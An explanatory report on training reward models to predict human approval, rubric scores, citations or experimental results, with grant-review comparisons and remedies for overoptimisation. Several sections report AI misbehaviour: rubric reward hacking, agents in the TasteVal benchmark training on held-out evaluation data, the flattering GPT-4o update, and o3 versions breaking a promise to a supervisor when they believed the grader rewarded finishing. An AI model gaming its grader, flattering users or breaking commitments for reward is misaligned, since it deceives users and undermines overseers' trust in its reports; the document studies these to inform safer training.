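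Running 2,000 checks isn't feasible for research plans and other work that takes weeks to carry out, because it would cost more than $5 million at the rates Si's team paid. A smaller audit can still compare groups of outputs. Si's team found a clear difference between AI and human ideas with only 43 projects. The developer would choose two groups that evaluators might treat differently, such as plans from two models, carry out a random sample from each, and test whether one group's scores fall further than the other's.

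## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

Developers can train a reward model to predict any label they can attach to past outputs. They usually choose evaluators' overall approval, but they can also use scores on separate criteria, citations, or the results of carrying out the work.

| Target | Delay | Cost | Noise | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's approval | Minutes | Many ratings from the same person | High, since nothing averages out that person's off days | Easy, through that person's blind spots |
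| Pooled approval | Days | Several labels per output | Lower, but shared bias remains | Easy wherever most evaluators share a bias |
| Separate criterion scores | Minutes, once the criteria exist | Expert time to write the criteria | Varies by criterion | Easy for criteria that reward including something, harder for those that penalise faults |
| Citations | Years | Almost nothing for published papers | High, because luck matters | Hard for real citations, easy for a model's prediction of them |
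| Results | Seconds to months | Almost nothing for a software test, thousands of dollars for a research project | Low if someone can repeat the work | Hard if the policy never sees the final test |

### One person's approval or a group's

If evaluators disagree for lasting reasons, a developer can model each one separately instead of averaging their ratings. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for research ideas in *TIGER*. Five language models each proposed one idea for each of 400 requests that people had submitted to an idea-generating service. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2, and three language models scored the same ideas. The team trained a separate reward model for each of the five evaluators and used these to train small policies.

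During policy training, another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording would not earn a higher score. A language model acting as a quality judge subtracted points for five faults, including inventing claims about earlier work and repeating earlier ideas.

Reward models trained on one PhD researcher's ratings put 76.6% and 80.0% of held-out pairs in the same order as that researcher. Reward models trained on the other PhD researcher's ratings scored 74.7% and 74.6%, so personal taste added only two to five percentage points. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings did much worse, at 46–67%, but they also received a literature review, which may explain part of the gap.

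To test the policies, Gu's team asked the same evaluators to choose between a policy's idea and one from GPT-4.1 without knowing which was which. The PhD researchers preferred their own policy's idea in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 pairs, or 60% overall. The 95% interval is about 47% to 71%, so the policies may have had no advantage. These choices check the reward model's scores, but they come from the people whose taste it had learned, and nobody carried out the ideas.

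The team also removed parts of the reward for the policy trained for approval from one of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra preferred the full version in 51 of 76 pairs against a version without the predicted-taste score, and in 69 of 76 against one without the quality judge. Judging by Terra's choices, training mainly on its predicted approval seems to have worked worse than training mainly on a list of faults.

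Most developers pool evaluators instead. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". They averaged the three most similar judgments, dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, and then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. Agreement, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise comes from the selection, as in the earlier example of keeping the best three of five labels. The selection also removes the pairs that could teach a reward model when people are divided.

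Replacing the group with a language model saves money but changes what is being predicted. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between two AI safety research proposals, judged against the preferences of experienced researchers. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the team kept labels given with strong confidence. On the resulting 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, while Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60%. With so few pairs, the model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

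### Scores on separate criteria

Grant reviewers score criteria such as significance and approach separately, and developers increasingly do something similar with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is usually a weighted average:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

Rubrics make it possible to score many answers using a small amount of expert time. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that collects a fixed amount of expert grading once, turns it into weighted criteria, and checks that the criteria reproduce the experts' ranking before using them in training. A developer can also trace a low reward to the criterion that caused it.

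However, adding up criteria can let an answer that fails the most important one outscore an answer that meets it. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for recognising an emergency and 1 point for each of six minor details. An answer that misses the emergency but includes every detail scores 6/11, or 0.55, while one that only recognises the emergency scores 0.45. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that changing only how the criteria combine, with their wording fixed, affected this kind of failure in medicine and dialogue, and partly in science, while changing the weights, the judge or the data did not. A developer can prevent this failure by giving points for the details only if the answer recognises the emergency.

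The type of criterion also matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training greatly raised scores on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Scores on criteria that penalise faults stayed flat or fell, and answers became longer and made more incorrect claims. The study did not establish that the criteria caused these changes, but most of the reward in its rubrics came from the first kind of criterion, and a policy can list relevant facts without getting them right.

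In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the sum with a method from educational testing. It treats the pattern of criteria met as evidence about one underlying quality, so it gives more weight to criteria that better distinguish among the answers the policy is currently writing. Their policy scored 1.7 points higher than one trained with a standard method, but they measured this gain with criterion scores, so it is not independent evidence that the answers improved.

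Training on separate criteria may not improve accuracy if a single overall rating is already available. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on five criteria, which reached 92.4% accuracy on the RewardBench test, and another on helpfulness alone, which reached 93.0%. Part of that test compares correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and programming, so it measures more than the annotators' approval. Scores for separate criteria still help a developer see why an answer did badly.

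### Whether citations escape the problem

Citations come from people who did not evaluate the original proposal and who could see the finished work. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and year, with one paper in each pair having many more citations than the other. They trained a model, the judge, to read both papers' titles and abstracts, reason in writing and pick the more cited paper.

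The best judge was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the strongest untrained model in the comparison. The judge also scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training data ended. The gains over untrained models persisted on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member or on similar topics, so fame and broad topic do not explain all of the gains.

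NIH percentile scores, by contrast, put only about 53% of pairs of funded grants in the right order by citations. This comparison doesn't show that the judge forecasts better than a study section, because Tong's pairs had large citation gaps, which made them easier to order, and abstracts usually report how the research turned out.

Tong's team then used a smaller judge to train a policy that proposes follow-up research. The policy wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three language models preferred the larger trained policy's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the team used an untrained model as the judge, the resulting policy still won 73.0% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on training the judge on citations.

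Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, object that having a model choose the more cited of two papers ignores how large the difference in citations is and lets the model rely on the popularity of a topic or the phrasing of results. They divided computer science papers into five levels by citations per year, from below about 0.3 to at least 40. They then had a language model extract each paper's research goal and idea, leaving out the results.

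Their reward model predicted the exact level for 48.0% of papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. After training with this reward, the share of a policy's ideas judged "impactful" rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. Three GPT models judged the ideas by majority vote, comparing each with the one in the original paper. The judges' individual rates for the trained policy ranged from 19.9% to 81.8%, so the increase is more informative than the final rate.

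This approach does not fully answer Kale's own objection. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the reward model can do well by recognising popular goals. During policy training it has to compare several ideas for the same goal, which it was not trained to do. Testing a reward model given only the goal would show how much of the 48% comes from the goal itself.

An example from the paper also suggests that claims of success can still earn approval. One of the trained policy's ideas, for detecting fake faces with several kinds of camera, included the claim that the method achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets. The evaluation counted the idea as impactful even though it was only a proposal.

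The case for predicting citations is that researchers cite work after its results are known, so citation counts contain information that was unavailable to anyone who approved the proposal. If a method fails, fewer people will build on it. Citation counts also combine the judgments of far more people than a grant panel does, and it would be hard to fool thousands of researchers.

But citers may share reviewers' tastes, and averaging does not remove a shared bias. Tong and colleagues themselves describe citations as a community's verdict. Their judge also chose the paper with the better peer review scores in 88.5% of pairs from a machine learning conference, and the one with more online attention in 86.3% of another set of pairs. These tests cannot show whether the judge learned about quality or about what attracts scientists' approval in general.

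Citations also favour certain kinds of work. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, and notes that this measure favours improvements to algorithms and efficiency that many other projects can use. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it is a bias for a developer who wants a policy to propose a slow but important experiment.

Policy training removes the main protection that citations offer, because no scientist tries to use the generated ideas and the policy only needs a high score from a model that reads a short text. Citations are therefore best understood as the approval of a larger and better-informed group than the reviewers. They are a useful check on reviewers' scores, but predicting them from text still requires guessing whether the work will succeed.

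### Results of carrying out the work

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research choices by the results of acting on them. A model designs experiments for one of eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs them and reports back. The model then chooses its next experiment. Each run may use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics processor and 120 hours in total.

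Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model with human experts by measuring how much computing each needs to reach the same score. If the best expert attempt takes 40 hours and the model matches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model receives its score on one set of data while it works, but its final score comes from a hidden set. This makes it harder to succeed by fitting quirks of the visible data, although both sets measure the same thing.

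TasteVal is a test, and nobody used it to train these models, but it shows what result labels would cost. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert run cost $9,123, including salary. The results are also noisy, because the same training procedure can produce a different score each time. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have about a third of the error of someone who guessed that each score would equal the last one. The best models' error was about halfway between the two.

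Result labels are open to their own kind of cheating. An auditing model looked for scores that agents had obtained by breaking the rules, people confirmed each case, and the team threw out those submissions. In a third of them, the agent had trained on the data meant for checking its work. None of the current frontier models' final submissions had this problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn attribute partly to careful task design.

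Their tasks also have unusually clear measures of success. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Real research often lacks an agreed measure, and short experiments provide little evidence about ideas that take years to prove useful. None of the 540 final submissions that the team classified contained a component new to the literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

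It makes sense for a developer to train the model to predict results where they are easy to check, as with code or calculations. For other tasks, the model can predict evaluators' pooled approval, with a small audit to check that approval against outcomes. Predicting one person's approval makes sense if that person is the user.

### Turning ratings into labels

Developers who train on approval still have to decide how to turn several people's ratings into a label. The table marks which choices suggested by grant research have been tested directly on reward models.

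| Choice | Evidence from grants | Evidence from reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating as a soft label | Some disagreement is probably systematic | Tested: better probabilities, mixed accuracy |
| Keep ties | Reviewers often cannot separate similar proposals | Tested: a certain share of ties helped |
| Estimate each rater's severity | Severity explains little of the disagreement | Tested: better score predictions, same order |
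| Give experts more weight | Experts' scores predicted output better | Inferred from grants |
| Trust clear rejections more than high praise | Reviewers agree more on which proposals to reject | Inferred from grants, with a limit from reward model theory |

Suppose that six of ten evaluators prefer answer A and four prefer B. A majority label records only that A won. A soft label records 0.6, and the loss becomes

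loss = −0.6 × log σ(d) − 0.4 × log σ(−d)

where d = r(A) − r(B), the gap between the two rewards.

| Gap d | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.25 |

As with the earlier vote of 73 to 27, the soft-label loss is lowest when the gap equals the log of the vote ratio, here log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The majority-label loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a pair that divided people. Entering the ten votes as ten separate labels would give the same average loss as the soft label. A developer who can afford only one label per pair can therefore use the ordinary loss without harm. The problem arises when a developer collects several labels for a pair and keeps only the majority choice.

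*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels. With a small Llama model and one dataset, soft labels gave lower accuracy on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher accuracy on a test of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%). With another dataset, soft labels were slightly more accurate on both. Soft labels more clearly improved the predicted probabilities. On the human preference test with the first dataset, the average squared error was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

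In the reinforcement learning test, a stronger reward model stood in for true quality. By that measure, the policy trained with majority labels soon got worse, while the one trained with soft labels kept its quality better. This fits Razin's finding that training depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. The finding also implies that soft labels slow learning, because they shrink those gaps.

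A soft label of 0.6 can mean that the two answers are nearly identical, or that they are very different and appeal to different people. Fang's team distinguished these cases by adding a rough label of good, normal or bad to each answer, which lets a model estimate both the answer's average quality and the spread of opinion about it. This raised RewardBench accuracy with the first dataset to between 78% and 82%, though the rough labels came from other models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains several reward models together, so that the share of models preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who preferred it.

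Soft labels do not always help. In hate-speech classification, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that they gave no significant gain over majority labels on posts that divided annotators. Modelling each annotator separately lowered accuracy on those posts but made the model less confident when it was wrong.

A tie can be labelled 0.5 in the same loss, which pulls the two rewards together. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that, for a fixed number of training pairs, including a certain proportion of ties improved reward models. Finer labels, such as "slightly better", also raised accuracy. They suggest giving the label a numerical meaning by telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Annotators may be poor at estimating that percentage, and the method assumes their errors average out.

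Another way to use the strength of a preference is to multiply the loss for each pair by that strength. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. The method Meta tried for Llama 2, which trains the model to give a larger gap in reward when the preference is stronger, left accuracy at 91.5%.

Severity cancels out when one person compares two answers, but it matters when people give separate scores. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models rater j's score as

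score = a_j × reward + b_j

where b_j is how generous the rater is and a_j is how far their scores spread out. With few ratings per person, these estimates are unreliable, so Raj moves each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on a rater's own estimate is

weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of the estimate)

If the variance in generosity between raters is 100 and the error variance of one rater's estimate is 300, that estimate gets a weight of 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25. A rater who seems to score 12 points below average is then treated as scoring 3 points below.

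The correction lowered the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.5 points to 23.3, on ratings from 1,394 people on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, since changing one person's scale does not change the order of their scores, so a developer who trains only on pairs does not need the correction. The gain depended on the underlying language model, and in one set of tests the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama-type models.

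Some raters differ in more than how generous they are and how widely they spread their scores. *VetScore* (2026) had annotators rate the potential harm in AI answers to veterinary questions, then estimated how harmful a claim must be before each annotator gives the next higher score. NIH reviewers differed similarly in how many weaknesses it took for them to lower a score. Such a model can identify unusual annotators, but it cannot show whether they are wrong.

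At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, scores from reviewers close to a proposal's subject predicted output better, which supports weighting evaluators by expertise. In the six-to-four example, suppose three of the people who preferred B are specialists and each counts twice. A then has 6 votes and B has 7, so the soft label for A falls from 0.60 to 0.46. The weight of two is arbitrary, and a developer should test which weights best predict results in an outcome audit. Specialists may also use the rating scale differently, so weighting their comparisons is safer than weighting their raw scores.

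This differs from weighting annotators by reliability, which *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes as an option when combining votes. If reliability means agreement with the other annotators, that method will give less weight to a lone specialist who notices a real error.

Reviewers agree more about which proposals fall below a funding line, so their rejections deserve more trust than their praise. A developer could therefore give more weight to labels that mark an answer as clearly bad, or subtract points for faults, as Gu's team did. But the grant evidence is mixed, because NIH scores were most predictive of citations among the very best applications.

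There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on rejections alone. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm in policy training. In the standard form of that training, an answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the top tenth by reward and less than 1% from the bottom half. Accurate rejections help steer the policy away from bad answers, but have little effect on it after that.

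Zhang's team tested this by revising rubrics to distinguish between two good answers or between two excellent ones. On health questions, the policy trained with the "good" rubrics beat a reference model 22.4% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the policy trained with the "excellent" rubrics. Using several varied pairs of excellent answers raised this to 34.4%. The judge was the same model that had written the rubrics, but scores on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria from experts, rose in the same order. Developers therefore need their most accurate labels for comparisons between excellent answers. Grant reviewers often disagree about the strongest proposals, so those comparisons are a good place to spend money on specialists and outcome checks.

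## Limiting how hard predicted approval is optimised

Developers can raise predicted approval through selection or adaptation. In selection, they generate many outputs and keep the one the reward model scores highest. In adaptation, whoever writes the outputs learns what earns a high score and writes accordingly. A funder selects when it picks applications, and applicants adapt between rounds. Policy training combines the two, because each step favours the policy's higher-scoring answers and makes later answers more like them.

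### Choosing the best of many outputs

Suppose that predicted approval and quality correlate at 0.3, that both follow a bell curve, and that we measure both in standard deviations from the average. Then

expected quality = 0.3 × predicted approval

The best of 100 outputs typically scores 2.5 standard deviations above average on predicted approval, so its expected quality is only 0.75 standard deviations above average. Choosing the top scorer also favours anything else that raises the score. The last column of the table assumes that predicted approval has a correlation of 0.5 with a confident tone, which is unrelated to quality.

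| Outputs to choose from | Predicted approval of the best | Its expected quality | Its expected confidence of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 1.93 |

A perfect judge of quality picking the best of three outputs would average 0.85, more than this reward model achieves when picking from 100.

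Quality never falls in the table, however many outputs the developer generates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a similar result for a reward model whose score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed error. Optimising such a score is inefficient but doesn't lower the true score. In their experiment, however, the true score eventually fell, so random error can't be the only problem.

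### When presentation is cheaper than quality

Adaptation depends on costs as well as correlations. Imagine an author who can raise a score by q points through better quality and by p points through better presentation. Each further point is harder to gain than the last, and quality costs four times as much:

cost = 4q² + p²

An author reaches any target with the least effort by working on both presentation and quality until the next small gain takes the same effort either way. This happens when 8q = 2p, or p = 4q, so four fifths of the rise in score comes from presentation. For a one-point rise, the author gains 0.8 points from presentation and 0.2 from quality, using 0.8 units of effort. Gaining the whole point through quality would take 4 units.

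This split does not depend on how well the score tracked quality beforehand. If quality had a variance of 1 in earlier work and presentation a variance of only 0.1, because nobody had yet put much effort into it, the score would have correlated with quality at 0.95. Even with a correlation that high, four fifths of any later gain would come from presentation. Validating the score on old work therefore offers little protection against adaptation.

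Quality still rises slightly in this example, but it can fall if quality and presentation compete for time or space, for instance when a policy fills an answer of limited length with reassurance instead of evidence.

### Promotional language in funded abstracts

The growth of promotional language in grant applications looks like adaptation. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects that NIH and related agencies funded between 1985 and 2020. Millar's team first found the adjectives whose frequency had changed, then read them in context to identify those that applicants used to promote their work. This produced the list of 139 words that Qiu's team later used.

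Of those words, 130 became more common, with a combined rise of 7,690 uses per million words, and nine became less common, with a combined fall of 686. The net increase is about 0.7% of the text, or nearly three promotional words in an average abstract. Adjectives as a whole were no more common in 2020 than in 1985, so promotional adjectives had replaced plainer ones. The share of abstracts with at least one promotional word rose from 72% to 97%.

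Applicants may have been following instructions rather than guessing at reviewers' tastes. NIH asks reviewers to score significance and innovation, and Millar and colleagues note that funders' requirements have changed, so applicants may feel they have to repeat the agency's terms. The team recommends that future work test this by comparing the wording of funding announcements with that of applications. Ordinary language change is another possible cause. "Novel" appeared in 36% of abstracts in 2020 and may now mean little more than "new". Some claims may also be true, since technology has made research possible on a huge scale.

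The study included no rejected applications, so it cannot show that promotional words win grants. In Qiu's comparison, promotional words made up only 0.04 percentage points more of the text in funded NIH applications than in rejected ones, far less than the rise of 0.7 points since 1985. Rejected applicants had therefore probably changed their writing almost as much as funded ones. This could be because everyone adapted to the same incentive, or because the language changed for reasons unrelated to funding.

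### How true scores rise and then fall

Gao's team was the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Human labels are expensive, so the team used a large reward model instead of people to supply the "true" scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each small model, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the true score throughout.

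They measured how far a policy had moved with the KL divergence. For each answer the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that answer has become, then average over answers. Picking the best of 100 answers gives a KL divergence of about 3.6. With d as its square root, two formulas fitted the true score well:

best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

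Here α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly that usefulness declines. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The small reward model's score kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the fall in the true score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

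They blame the decline mainly on answers unlike any in the training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models performed little better than chance.

These curves probably understate the problem. The "true" score was itself a prediction of human approval, so the experiment measured how far the policy drifted from approval but not the gap between approval and quality.

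Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. Using GPT-4's judgments as the true score, it found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

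### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

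The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. Both favourable checks depended largely on approval, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning it. Because several things changed at once, we cannot tell from this case how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone.

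### Models that side with their grader

In the examples so far, a policy learns by trial and error which behaviour is rewarded. A model might also learn to work out what its grader will reward and act on that, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training.

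The researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred that the task be finished. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

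| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9% is the striking result. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend, on average, across 14 coding tests, where the preferences were about harmless style choices.

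The result may not hold for all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both studies concern reinforcement learning in general, without isolating training on human approval. If reward-seeking develops in such training, replacing a flawed reward model may help less than developers expect, because the policy could adjust as soon as it learned what the new model rewards.

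Researchers are beginning to measure the pressures that make a trait like this spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for doing so, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The measurements are meant to give researchers a shared way to compare and test the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits become more or less common during training.

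*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to do something similar in a small simulation:

change in the trait = covariance of (trait, factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability)

For example, if 20% of a policy's answers are flattering and one round of training makes each of them 1.5 times as probable, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, and 30% of answers are now flattering. This can happen even if flattery itself earns no reward, since flattering answers might score higher because they also happen to be more complete.

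*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, presumably because working out what the grader will reward is useful in every task, unlike a task-specific trick. If that is right, adding more kinds of task to remove particular shortcuts could encourage reward-seeking, which is the most general shortcut.

### Using scores only to reject weak work

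One remedy is to use predicted approval only to remove poor work. The Spanish foundation La Caixa does this with grant applications, as Sandström and Thelwall describe. A language model scores every application, and two experts briefly check those with the lowest scores. If both agree that an application is weak, the foundation rejects it. All other applications get three detailed reviews.

The procedure has reduced the number of reviews only slightly, and an invented example shows why. Full review of 100 applications takes 300 reports. If the model flags 20 applications and the experts confirm 12 of them, the foundation saves 36 reports but needs 40 quick checks. If a quick check takes a quarter as long as a full report, the net saving is equivalent to 26 reports, or about 9%. The human checks use up much of the saving, but they protect good applications from the model's mistakes.

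Filtering also gives up some quality. In the selection example, rejecting the lower-scoring half of outputs and choosing at random from the rest gives an expected quality of 0.24, compared with 0.75 for choosing the highest-scoring of 100. Filtering is therefore a bad choice if quality keeps rising steadily with the score, but a better one if the score identifies weak outputs well and ranks the rest badly, as grant scores may.

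The equivalent in training is to cap the reward, so that all answers above a certain score receive the same reward. A cap limits how much a policy can gain from presentation, but it does not change the share of the gain that comes from presentation. If the policy in the adaptation example starts one point below the cap, 0.8 of the point it gains in reaching the cap still comes from presentation.

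### Lotteries and ties

Some funders go further and choose by lot among proposals that pass review. According to Dushnitsky, Eggers and colleagues (2023), in *Randomisation as a tool for organisational decision-making*, experts at the British Academy decide only whether each proposal is fundable. If there isn't enough money for all the fundable proposals, each has an equal chance in a draw. At the Swiss National Science Foundation, experts rank all proposals, and the foundation draws lots only among those near the funding line.

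Funders adopted lotteries because reviewers seemed able to identify very good and mediocre proposals but struggled to rank those in between. A lottery also weakens the incentive to adapt proposals to reviewers. At the British Academy, an applicant whose proposal is clearly fundable gains nothing from polishing it further. In the Swiss system, polish can still move a proposal from the draw to guaranteed funding, but the funder makes more use of its reviewers' knowledge.

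Drawing lots among the proposals that pass discards whatever information their scores contained. Thelwall and colleagues point out that any score that tends to agree with experts will, by the experts' standards, pick better proposals than chance. How much better depends on the correlation. If scores and quality correlate at 0.1 among the proposals that pass, funding the top half by score gives an average quality only 0.08 standard deviations higher than drawing lots. A funder might well accept that loss in exchange for less polishing of proposals. It would also learn whether scores above the bar predict results, because a draw funds proposals with a range of passing scores.

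A developer who picks among finished answers can use a lottery directly, choosing at random from all the answers whose scores are too close to separate. A lottery makes less sense in training. If the developer gives a reward of 1 to an answer drawn at random from several near-equal ones, each has the same expected reward, so the draw adds noise without favouring any of them on average.

Treating near-equal scores as ties has the same average effect without the noise. Policy training often compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request, so if all the answers tie, training favours none of them. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained policies on groups of eight answers, describes tied groups as carrying no training signal.

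Some versions of this method magnify small differences between scores instead of treating them as ties, because they divide each answer's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. For example, if four answers have rewards of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73, division turns their differences from the average into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 would give the same values, so differences too small for the reward model to measure reliably count as much as large ones.

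A developer can prevent this by never dividing by less than some minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, the same four leads shrink to between −0.15 and 0.15. The choice matters because near-ties can be common. In one part of the training described in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026), 44% of groups had a spread below the researchers' threshold.

A funder's lottery ends with somebody receiving a grant, but a tie leaves the policy unchanged, so the developer learns nothing new about which answers were better. Ties also don't correct a bias large enough to create clear gaps in reward. They need to be in place from the beginning, because in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, traits that a policy had picked up from a judge's scores remained after most of the reward signal had disappeared.

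### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point:

objective = average predicted reward − β × KL divergence

(This β sets the size of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in Gao's formulas.) The penalty keeps the policy closer to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. But it restrains good changes along with bad ones, and in Gao's experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with the penalty had higher predicted scores than those trained without it, but no higher true scores. Gao's team warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

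KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of risk. Changes that don't affect quality can produce a large divergence, and a small, targeted change can do serious harm. Reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how many labels the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

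gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of labelled comparisons, σ the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the limit, and the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

Extra labels help little. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 37%. The useful distance grows with the logarithm of M, so as a rough rule, a developer with ten times as many labels can choose from ten times as many answers.

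Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with labels from a large reward model. The peak gain followed the square root of log M closely, even after they made a third of the labels wrong to imitate human inconsistency. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human labels or by training a policy, so developers should use it as a guide to proportions, not to calculate a safe distance.

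### Fresh labels on new outputs

If a reward model fails because the policy now writes answers unlike those in the training data, the developer can collect labels on the new answers and retrain it. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of labelling divide the total distance d into equal parts, the final true score rises by

β × d × log k

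Each doubling of the number of rounds gives the same improvement, 0.69 × β × d, but requires twice as much additional labelling as the previous doubling. The team derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

Fresh labels make the reward model match evaluators' judgements again, but they don't correct a bias the evaluators share. OpenAI's ratings for GPT-4o came from real users, and their approval seems to have made the model more prone to flattery.

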